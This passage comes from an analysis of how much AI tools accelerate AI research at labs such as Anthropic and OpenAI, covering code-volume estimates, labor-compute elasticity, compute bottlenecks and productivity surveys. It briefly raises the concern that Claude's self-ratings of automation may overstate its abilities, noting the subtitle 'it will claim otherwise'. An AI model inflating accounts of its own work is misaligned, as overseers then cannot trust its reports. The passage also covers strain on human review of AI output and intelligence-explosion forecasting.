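How well they cancel is partly luck. When σ moves a little away from one, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

β(1 − β) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happened to be close to that. If the code had grown thirtyfold, the same method would give an uplift of 3.5 with σ at 0.5 and 8.5 with σ at 2. Code volume will therefore become a worse guide to uplift as it keeps growing.

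The table can also be used to put a lower bound on σ. Kwa finds it reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17 percent of their time on it. Both beliefs imply a σ of at least 0.5. This bound is informal and covers only the trade-off between coding and everything else, but unlike the GATE value, it comes from AI research.

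The share of time spent coding matters much more than σ. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people found reasonable when asked, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift falls to 2 if coding took only a third of researchers' time before AI, and is 4.3 if it took 70 percent.

So far every line of code has counted equally, but AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code on which a large training run depends. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, which are complements, and setting the high-stakes speedup to the cube root of the low-stakes one. If people used to divide their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes code must now be written 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast to account for the eightfold volume. The uplift then drops to about 2.5. It ranges from 2.3 to 2.7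 across the divisions of coding time that Kwa considers plausible.

Verbose code lowers the estimate more. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code. Accounting for uneven speedups as well gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains more than about a factor of two, because the increase at Anthropic went from 2.5 times in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times within two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier.

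Some code works and isn't padded but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If people choose sensibly, someone who writes such code 25 times as fast as by hand, when they could have spent the time on ordinary code, must value it at least 1/25 as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand. That is a low minimum, and people may not be choosing sensibly, since writing code with AI can be fun.

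In an earlier Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. If 27 percent of the new code were worth nothing, which is a harsh assumption, the eightfold increase would shrink to 5.8 and the simple estimate of uplift, its square root, to 2.4. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects the correction should be larger. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. The same square-root estimate would then put uplift at about 1.6.

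Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Rush's objection seems strong enough to keep 1.6 in the range, because nobody outside Anthropic can check how much of the code is useful. But all of these figures assume that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### Which tasks stay with people

Researchers' expectations from 2024 are a useful baseline for how the tasks left to people have changed. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. All of them expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. They also thought monitoring training runs would be relatively easy to automate. They disagreed about automating detailed experiment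 planning and engineering for speed and scale.

The interviewees' ordering of tasks has held up better than their timing. Two optimists predicted that within five years AI agents would turn a researcher's plain-language description into working code and experiments. About two years later, OpenAI described a system that does roughly this. One pessimist called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. That bound now looks too low for the leading laboratories if Kwa's estimates are even roughly right.

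OpenAI's agents are still uneven at implementation. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its coding agents helped with research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. So some of the engineering that the 2024 interviewees were unsure about remains partly manual.

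AI now has some skill at choosing the next experiment, too. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Much of the daily work of research is a series of such choices. But in this test a person had already picked the project and carried it to the point where the choice arose.

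Agents do much worse when they have to supply the idea as well. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and at best achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. The test covered only one technique from one paper, and the agents might have done better on another. Still, it tests the ability to invent a method more directly than asking agents to choose a next step does, and the result suggests that making good individual decisions isn't yet enough for agents to carry out a good project.

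The human list also includes decisions that people may want to keep however capable AI becomes, because someone has to answer for the outcome. At OpenAI, for example, people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions probably take few hours of work, but a project can wait a long time for one. Applying Amdahl's law to hours of work can leave out that delay.

AI increases the amount of work that people have to review. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

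Amdahl's law can be adjusted to include the time spent checking the AI's work. Suppose AI does half of the old work ten times as fast, but checking the result takes a quarter of the time that the work once took by hand. What used to be a day's work then takes 0.5 days for the unchanged tasks, 0.05 for the AI-assisted ones and 0.125 for checking. Checking lowers the speedup from 1.8 to about 1.5, and the ceiling from 2 to 1.6. A faster AI doesn't reduce the checking time, which falls only if the output becomes more reliable or quicker to check.

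Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools that show what their agents are doing and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents instead of reading every output. This saves time but risks missing mistakes. Other scientists face the same pressure. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output, because faster early stages had moved the bottleneck to later ones.

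### How much of the research does Claude lead?

All of these calculations need a figure for the share of research that AI has taken over, and Anthropic has published the most direct estimate. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

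To get this number, Anthropic sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each category by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. The ratings build on a scale from 0 to 5 proposed in Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, June 2026), which also lists more than sixty AI research tasks. Rating tasks one by one is clearly better than counting lines of code, because it covers planning and interpretation as well as programming.

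The 26 percent figure is uncertain for three reasons. Anthropic published only the totals, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check whether the categories are sensible or the ratings fair. The raters were also Anthropic's own models, and AI may overrate its own abilities. Owen and Bye subtitled their article on automating AI research "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Finally, if the weights reflect current working hours, they give too little weight to the automated tasks, for the same reason that current timesheets understate p.

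The 26 percent of work that Claude leads is not the same as p in Amdahl's law, so putting it into the ceiling formula doesn't give the limit on Anthropic's actual speedup. The formula would give 1.35 with a fixed recipe and about 2.2 with σ at 0.61, both lower than Kwa's central estimate of uplift. A researcher who designs an experiment and has Claude write the code benefits greatly from AI on a task that Claude may not lead. Such tasks count toward p but may not count toward the 26 percent. People also spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, which has the opposite effect. The index is a better measure of how quickly the human-led share is shrinking than of how fast research is going.

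The available methods disagree even on how fast the human-only share of work is shrinking. Anthropic's task list wasn't public, so Tadepalli estimated the share from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumed that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Using the lengths of 96 tasks that skilled people had completed for METR, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. METR measured a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023. At that pace, human-only work would shrink by about 70 percent in half a year. By Anthropic's index, the work that Claude didn't lead shrank by only about a quarter between February and August.

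Some of that gap comes from definitions, because a company can take months to hand over work that a model can already do. The assumption that only a task's length matters is also doubtful. OpenAI's agents did far better at checking training runs than at inference code, and you can't tell from a task's length whether anyone can verify the result.

If the time horizon grew half as fast because reinforcement learning gains flattened, then by Tadepalli's method, human-only work would shrink by a little under half in six months, instead of by 70 percent. It could shrink even more slowly, because much of it can't be checked quickly and automatically.

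## How far does limited experiment compute hold back faster researchers?

Even if AI took over every task that people still do, a laboratory would need compute to test its ideas. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will improve a model, so they try it on small models first and repeat the test on larger ones if the results look promising. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes labor and compute as limiting each other's value, because progress requires both ideas and the compute to test them.

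When machine time limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, the value of faster researchers depends on how well they can choose experiments and how many they can fit into that time. Suppose a laboratory has machines for ten tests a week and one idea in ten works, so it gets one useful result a week on average. AI then triples the number of ideas its researchers can prepare for testing. If they pick ten of the thirty at random, they still get one useful result a week. If they use the time saved to weed out weak ideas, and a fifth of the tests then succeed, they get two. They might also shrink the tests, or stop hopeless ones early, and fit twenty into the same machine time.

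The time an experiment takes to run is a separate constraint from the amount of compute available. Everyone who needs the result of a week-long test must wait for it, and extra chips mostly let a laboratory run more tests at once rather than finish each one sooner. The usual formulas include the amount of compute but not this running time, which most of Forethought's interviewees named as the bottleneck.

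### A formula for labor and compute

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

F = [γ · K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is the research effort that goes into software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labor, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity σ now measures how easily labor replaces compute, so the previous section's values for different kinds of labor don't apply. If K and L both start at 1, F also starts at 1, and its later value is the speedup in software progress.

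When σ is one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function K^γ · L^(1 − γ). Greenblatt's rule is this case with γ = 0.45. When σ is below one, the speedup stays below γ^(−σ/(1 − σ)), no matter how much labor the laboratory adds.

The table keeps experiment compute fixed and uses Greenblatt's weight throughout. Estimates of σ for labor and capital elsewhere in the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and 0.7 is an estimate for American manufacturing.

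| Research labor multiplied by | σ = 1 | σ = 0.87 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Any amount | no ceiling | about 200 | 6.4 | 1.9 |

The bottom rows show why people who argue about an intelligence explosion care so much about σ. σ hardly matters for a modest speedup. At Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift, 2.5, software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.7 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.6 with σ at 0.7.

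The weight given to compute matters more at this scale. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt also finds it somewhat plausible that the exponents are 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. Tripling labor then speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.2 if labor has the larger exponent and 1.4 if compute does, a wider range than the table's second row covers. Greenblatt trusts the Cobb-Douglas form for increases of up to about thirtyfold and is less sure of it beyond that.

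Laboratories' spending could help narrow down the weight on experiment compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, a laboratory that minimizes its costs divides its research budget between experiment compute and researchers in proportion to their powers. Greenblatt's preferred numbers imply that it spends slightly less on compute than on researchers. If it instead spent twice as much on compute as on researchers, compute's power would be two thirds, close to the most pessimistic of Greenblatt's alternatives.

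Anthropic seems to consider compute a tighter limit than Greenblatt does. It reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated that AI assistance would need to provide roughly ten times that gain, or about fortyfold, to double its overall progress. Greenblatt's estimate was 5.3. Greenblatt credits software with two thirds of AI progress, so doubling overall progress requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast. With σ at 0.7, that takes an eightfold increase in labor, which is also roughly what Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to require. A fortyfold requirement would imply a σ of about 0.55.

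The 0.55 figure depends on the assumption that Anthropic meant researcher uplift in the strict sense. Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic's staff survey may have mostly captured general impressions, in which case a "fortyfold" answer might correspond to a much smaller real gain.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company minimising its costs will respond to relative prices. If wages rise compared with the price of compute, and the company then buys much more compute per employee, compute must be a good replacement for labor. If the mix barely changes, the company probably needs the two in fairly fixed proportions. Their first equation expresses this directly:

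ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. With that elasticity, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to wages. If compute stayed fixed, tripling labor would double research effort and a tenfold increase in labor would raise it about fivefold. Research effort would keep rising without limit as the company added labor.

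Their second equation accounts for the growth of the models. A test that was informative for a small model in 2019 may reveal little about one trained with thousands of times more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they took as proportional to its experiment compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but with a standard error of 0.18, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, faster researchers make no extra progress with the same number of near-frontier experiments.

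The two answers come from measuring the same history in different units. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute's share of spending grew. When an input gets cheaper and its share of spending grows, buyers must be switching to it readily, which makes it a substitute for labor. But training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured in experiments, compute's share of spending grew even as it became more expensive relative to labor, so buyers must find it hard to replace.

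Both estimates rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of experiment compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this seriously weakens the estimate from the second equation, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption.

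If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, then training compute appears on both sides of the second equation and cancels out of the part used to estimate σ. The estimate then depends on how headcount changed with relative prices among companies with similar training compute. If hiring didn't respond to those prices, the estimate would be close to zero, whatever the real relation between researchers and experiments.

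The first estimate uses somewhat better data but has a different weakness. Compute prices fell while compute budgets rose for the whole decade, and the equation attributes the larger budgets to the lower prices. Companies might have bought more compute largely because investors gave them more money, or because larger models kept working better. The inputs are also rough. The headcounts mix researchers with other staff, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the compute prices depend on guesses about which chips each company was using.

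Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first equation were right, adding training compute to it should have left the estimate unchanged, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This is a good reason to distrust the first equation, but it doesn't show that the second is right. Every value of σ in the table above lies between the two results, so the study gives no basis for choosing among them.

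### Can a figure from factories stand in?

When Epoch AI took up the question, it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in AI research. It instead used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that if labor and compute were such strong complements, a software-driven acceleration would run out of compute before efficiency had improved tenfold.

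Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that Forethought labels as rough. Davidson gave labor and compute equal weight and calculated that Epoch AI's figure would cap software progress at about six times its present speed. The cap is sensitive to small choices. With Greenblatt's weight, it is 6.4 times the present speed, or 7.4 if the exponent in the formula is rounded from −0.43 to −0.4, as Davidson does.

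Davidson finds any cap below tenfold implausible, drawing on conversations with AI researchers about what a laboratory could do with practically unlimited thinking: improve every part of its software, generate far better ideas, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. A washing machine factory has much less room for such improvements. Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a cap of at least thirtyfold.

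Several of Davidson's other arguments are weaker when AI does only part of the research. One is that the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold in the economic studies, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labor many thousandfold. This is a fair objection to using the studies' figure to predict an explosion. But a researcher uplift of 2 or 3 is close to the range the studies cover, so the main reason to doubt the figure in that case is that laboratories differ from factories.

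Studies that follow businesses for longer tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that very fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. With partial automation, people still do much of the reorganising, and they may take months to learn how to design experiments when code takes little effort to produce. A short-run elasticity is therefore probably the better guide to the first year or two.

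Davidson also notes that the factory studies measure the effect of more workers, while AI could provide smarter ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. A better researcher wastes fewer experiments, so this kind of improvement should depend less on extra compute. But the AI systems of 2026 helped most with implementation and did badly when Owen and Bye asked them to invent a training technique. Until that changes, most of the gain is closer to having more researchers than to having better ones.

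Davidson's point that AI can improve in more than one way still holds when research is only partly automated. In the constant-elasticity function, the scarcest input holds back everything else. In practice, a laboratory can shift its effort to work that needs little experiment compute, such as producing better training data or improving the software through which a model uses tools. If those routes stay productive, a shortage of compute slows the laboratory less than the formula predicts.

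The two sides disagree about whether progress could one day run thirty times as fast, but they disagree less about this scenario. Tripling labor makes software progress 1.8 times as fast at Davidson's lower value of 0.83, and 1.7 times as fast at Epoch AI's 0.7. If both sides used Greenblatt's weight, they would nearly agree on how much tripling labor speeds up progress now.

### Small tests and large models

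Davidson's most important objection is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only as a way to run them. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality with the same machines. As such methods accumulate, they would ease the shortage of compute.

A sceptic can reply that the new method also improves the largest models. The laboratory will use it to train a more capable system, and experiments on older models may not predict how that system behaves. In Whitfill and Wu's formal version of this argument, a better method raises the effective compute of experiments and of the final training run by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory can run does not change.

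The number of useful tests a laboratory can run depends on how small a test can be. Whitfill and Wu assume that experiment compute is a third of training compute. At that ratio, a laboratory can't run even one test at full scale. It can run three if tests at a tenth of full scale are good enough, and 333 if tests at a thousandth are. If researchers learn to predict how large models behave from tests a hundred times smaller, they gain as much as if the company had bought a hundred times as many machines.

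Reinforcement learning offers evidence for both sides. A laboratory that judged by early scores alone would have rejected the longer reasoning that did better later in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, and it would have missed the levelling off that Cheng and colleagues saw only in their extended run. But Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of their longest run from the first. Stopping halfway would have saved half of that run's compute, which is useful but far from a thousandfold reduction.

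Davidson answers the sceptic with historical evidence. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell considerably. Progress in methods didn't slow down, though it should have if such experiments were essential.

This is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero and only near-frontier tests count. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of people working on AI also grew greatly in those years. More researchers may have made up for scarcer large experiments, and progress might have been faster with more of both. The decade also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning on reasoning models, which only became a large part of training near its end. If gains from that method flatten and laboratories look for a replacement,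 how much limited compute slows them will depend largely on whether the replacement's benefits are visible in small models.

### How much compute goes to research?

The calculations so far hold experiment compute fixed, which isolates the effect of faster researchers. In practice, laboratories can buy more machines or move them from other uses. Anthropic already uses most of its machines for research. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

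Research and development in this accounting includes final training runs, so experiment compute is only part of it. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly spent one dollar on research for every three on training. If Anthropic split its total the same way, experiments would take a quarter of it. Research and development made up more than half of $8.9 billion, or at least about $4.5 billion, so experiments would have taken about $1.1 billion or more in six months. The true figure could easily be higher, since "training" may include many trial runs whose models the company never released.

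In September 2026, Anthropic published estimates of how it allocated compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the figures for one week in mid-July. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of its compute for AI research and development (not its total compute), and that safety work used about 6 percent.

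The 12 percent is lower than the 26 percent of research work that Claude led in August, according to Anthropic's index. If the two measures cover similar activities, then people were still directing the most compute-intensive experiments, and the work that AI led used relatively little compute. That would make sense for a company that can tolerate few mistakes in its largest runs. But the comparison is loose, because the index weights tasks by staff time and the two figures come from different months.

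Anthropic already uses so much of its compute for research that it can't multiply its experiments many times over by taking machines away from customers. It could take them from final training runs, but that would slow the other source of overall progress. Most additional experiment compute therefore has to come from new purchases. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

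Compute growth like this can hide a bottleneck. Lorica reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. That finding is compatible with a low σ, because a company that keeps buying machines may never find out how badly it would do without them. Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling labor alone speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.8, while tripling both labor and experiment compute speeds it up by a factor of 3. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand both together, and that added research compute therefore explains a large part of its recent acceleration.

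Laboratories were already expanding their compute rapidly before AI did much of their research, and the earlier pace of software progress depended on that expansion. Compute growth therefore makes progress faster than before only if it exceeds the old trend. If compute growth slows, AI assistance has to make up for the shortfall before it can raise progress above its earlier pace.

Because AI research depends on compute, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies disclose how they use their compute and move much of it away from work that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping such work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their illustrative company starts with 64 percent of its compute on this work, so the cap would leave it with less than a quarter of its former research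 compute.

The constant-elasticity function gives a rough estimate that if all of that compute went to experiments and labor stayed the same, software progress would fall to about half its former pace, both under Cobb-Douglas and with σ at 0.7. But to restore the old pace, researchers would have to be 3.3 times as productive under Cobb-Douglas and about 17 times as productive with σ at 0.7. An actual cap would slow progress more than this, because final training runs and AI research agents also use that compute.

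Compute could also become scarce without a cap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. They could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of that compute. Demand had already raised the hourly price of chips by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

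Companies can't indefinitely grow their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the total triples, would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production allows, and production already takes nearly $1 trillion of investment a year. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to be about 1.3 times as productive to make up for one year in which experiment compute tripled instead of quadrupling.

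## How much faster do AI tools make individual researchers?

Most of the calculations so far assume a researcher uplift of 2 to 3, in line with what Kwa inferred from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Other studies measure the effect of AI more directly, by timing people who work with and without it or by asking them how much it helps. Timed trials from 2025 found anything from a slowdown to a modest gain, while people surveyed in early 2026 typically reported gains of 1.4 to 4 times. Models improved a lot between the trials and the surveys, which explains part of the gap. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

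### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment, now mainly of historical interest, ran from February to June 2025. METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had cut their time by about 20 percent, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. They actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

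The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026 because the developers used early-2025 models and, according to Kwa, the result was partly due to their inexperience with AI. The developers' overestimate is still relevant because METR knew of no other study that had both timed people and asked them how much time they had saved.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects supplied more than 800 tasks.

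| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

The late-2025 results are compatible with no speedup, but METR doesn't take them at face value because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks by hand. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably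 made people less willing to work without AI.

Leaving tasks out of the study can change the result a great deal. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) calculated a speedup of about 6 percent across the whole sample. Suppose a developer leaves out every task that AI makes ten times as fast, and these tasks are a quarter of the developer's work, measured by how long it would take by hand. If AI saves 6 percent of the time on everything else, it saves 27 percent overall, but the measured saving would still be only 6 percent.

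TFD also looked for large gains among the tasks that developers did submit. The speedup was 12 percent on tasks they had expected AI to shorten substantially, and the developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25 percent. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, but even these gains were far from a doubling of speed. This is some evidence against very large gains in late 2025, though it can't rule them out for the tasks that developers held back.

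Coding agents also made the time per task harder to define. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, and some participants found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable for these reasons, but concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially. The method becomes less reliable as AI improves, because the people and tasks that gain the most are the first to drop out. In July, METR (2026) still considered it very difficult to run an accurate experiment comparing researchers with and without AI.

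### Asking technical workers

A survey avoids this problem, because nobody has to give up their tools. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April. Respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed organizations. The sample was not random. METR found many participants through GitHub, academic directories and its staff's contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. Those who did may have had unusual experiences with AI or unusually strong opinions about it.

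METR asked people how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. It also asked three questions about the value of their work: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

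METR gives an example of how the two can come apart. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does the rest of the week's work as before. Counting by the time that the same work would have taken without AI, her speedup is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

But without AI she would have spent those four hours on her usual work, not three weeks building a website. If the website is worth no more to her project than four ordinary hours, AI has added nothing to the value of her week. People use AI most where it saves the most time, so speed estimates tend to exceed the gain in value, which is what matters for researcher uplift.

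The median survey respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and METR's own trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced developers around that time. The trial studied a different group, but the mismatch is another reason to suspect that the survey answers are too high.

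METR doubted that the gains were as large as reported. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that its staff were more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, though they might also have overcorrected or had work that AI helps with less. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought even that person had gained more in quantity than in value.

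The questions about months and about the fraction of value also gave noticeably different results, though they should match, since someone who would have produced half the value needs about twice as long. METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent of their salary. That is consistent with a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and most of the benefit from an employee's extra output goes to the employer. METR suggests a stricter version in which some participants actually lose their tools for a month.

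Dividing the survey's value estimates by 1.5 to correct for the estimation error found in the 2025 trial lowers their range from 1.4–2 to roughly 0.9–1.3, leaving almost no gain. This correction is probably too large, because the respondents had used coding agents for seven months on average and people may judge large effects more accurately than small ones. Still, the trial is a good reason to treat 2 as nearer the top than the middle of the plausible range for this group.

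### Anthropic's staff surveys

These respondents mostly worked outside the leading AI companies, whose staff have better models and more practice with them. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about several models, but its surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 participants. METR describes its own estimate of a twofold gain in March 2026 as consistent with the Opus 4.6 survey. But when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the risk from automated research. METR objected to the small sample, the overly coarse answer options, and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

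The next survey was larger and the reported gain was higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. That last condition is meant to exclude work like the researcher's website. But Anthropic suspected that many respondents hadn't thought carefully about it, and it expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think about how long their current tasks would take by hand, which would include work like the website.

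Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure much more strongly. Writing for Redwood Research in April, Greenblatt estimated that the uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. This was a low-confidence guess from outside the company, so it doesn't refute the poll. But Greenblatt used the strict definition of researcher uplift, whereas Anthropic had published few details of what it asked its staff to estimate.

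### Counting code

Counts of merged code don't depend on anyone's memory or interpretation of a question. At Anthropic, the amount merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It started rising in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Claude's share of the merged code rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026.

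Anthropic reported much higher figures to investors ahead of its stock market listing. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes an amended version from early November. According to that version, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September, and engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

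If the two counts are comparable, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. Some of that growth may come from different definitions, because the earlier chart divided the code among everyone who had contributed any in the past twelve months, while the filing refers to engineers. Agents that work for hours without supervision could also produce a jump this large, because the amount of code then depends less on how many hours people work.

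People can't be checking all this code the way they used to. Suppose engineers once spent half their day writing code, and reading a line takes a tenth as long as writing it did. Reading 45 times the old output would then take more than two working days for each day's code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase, and it must now do much of the checking that engineers once did. In mid-2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as code written by people, though not all agreed.

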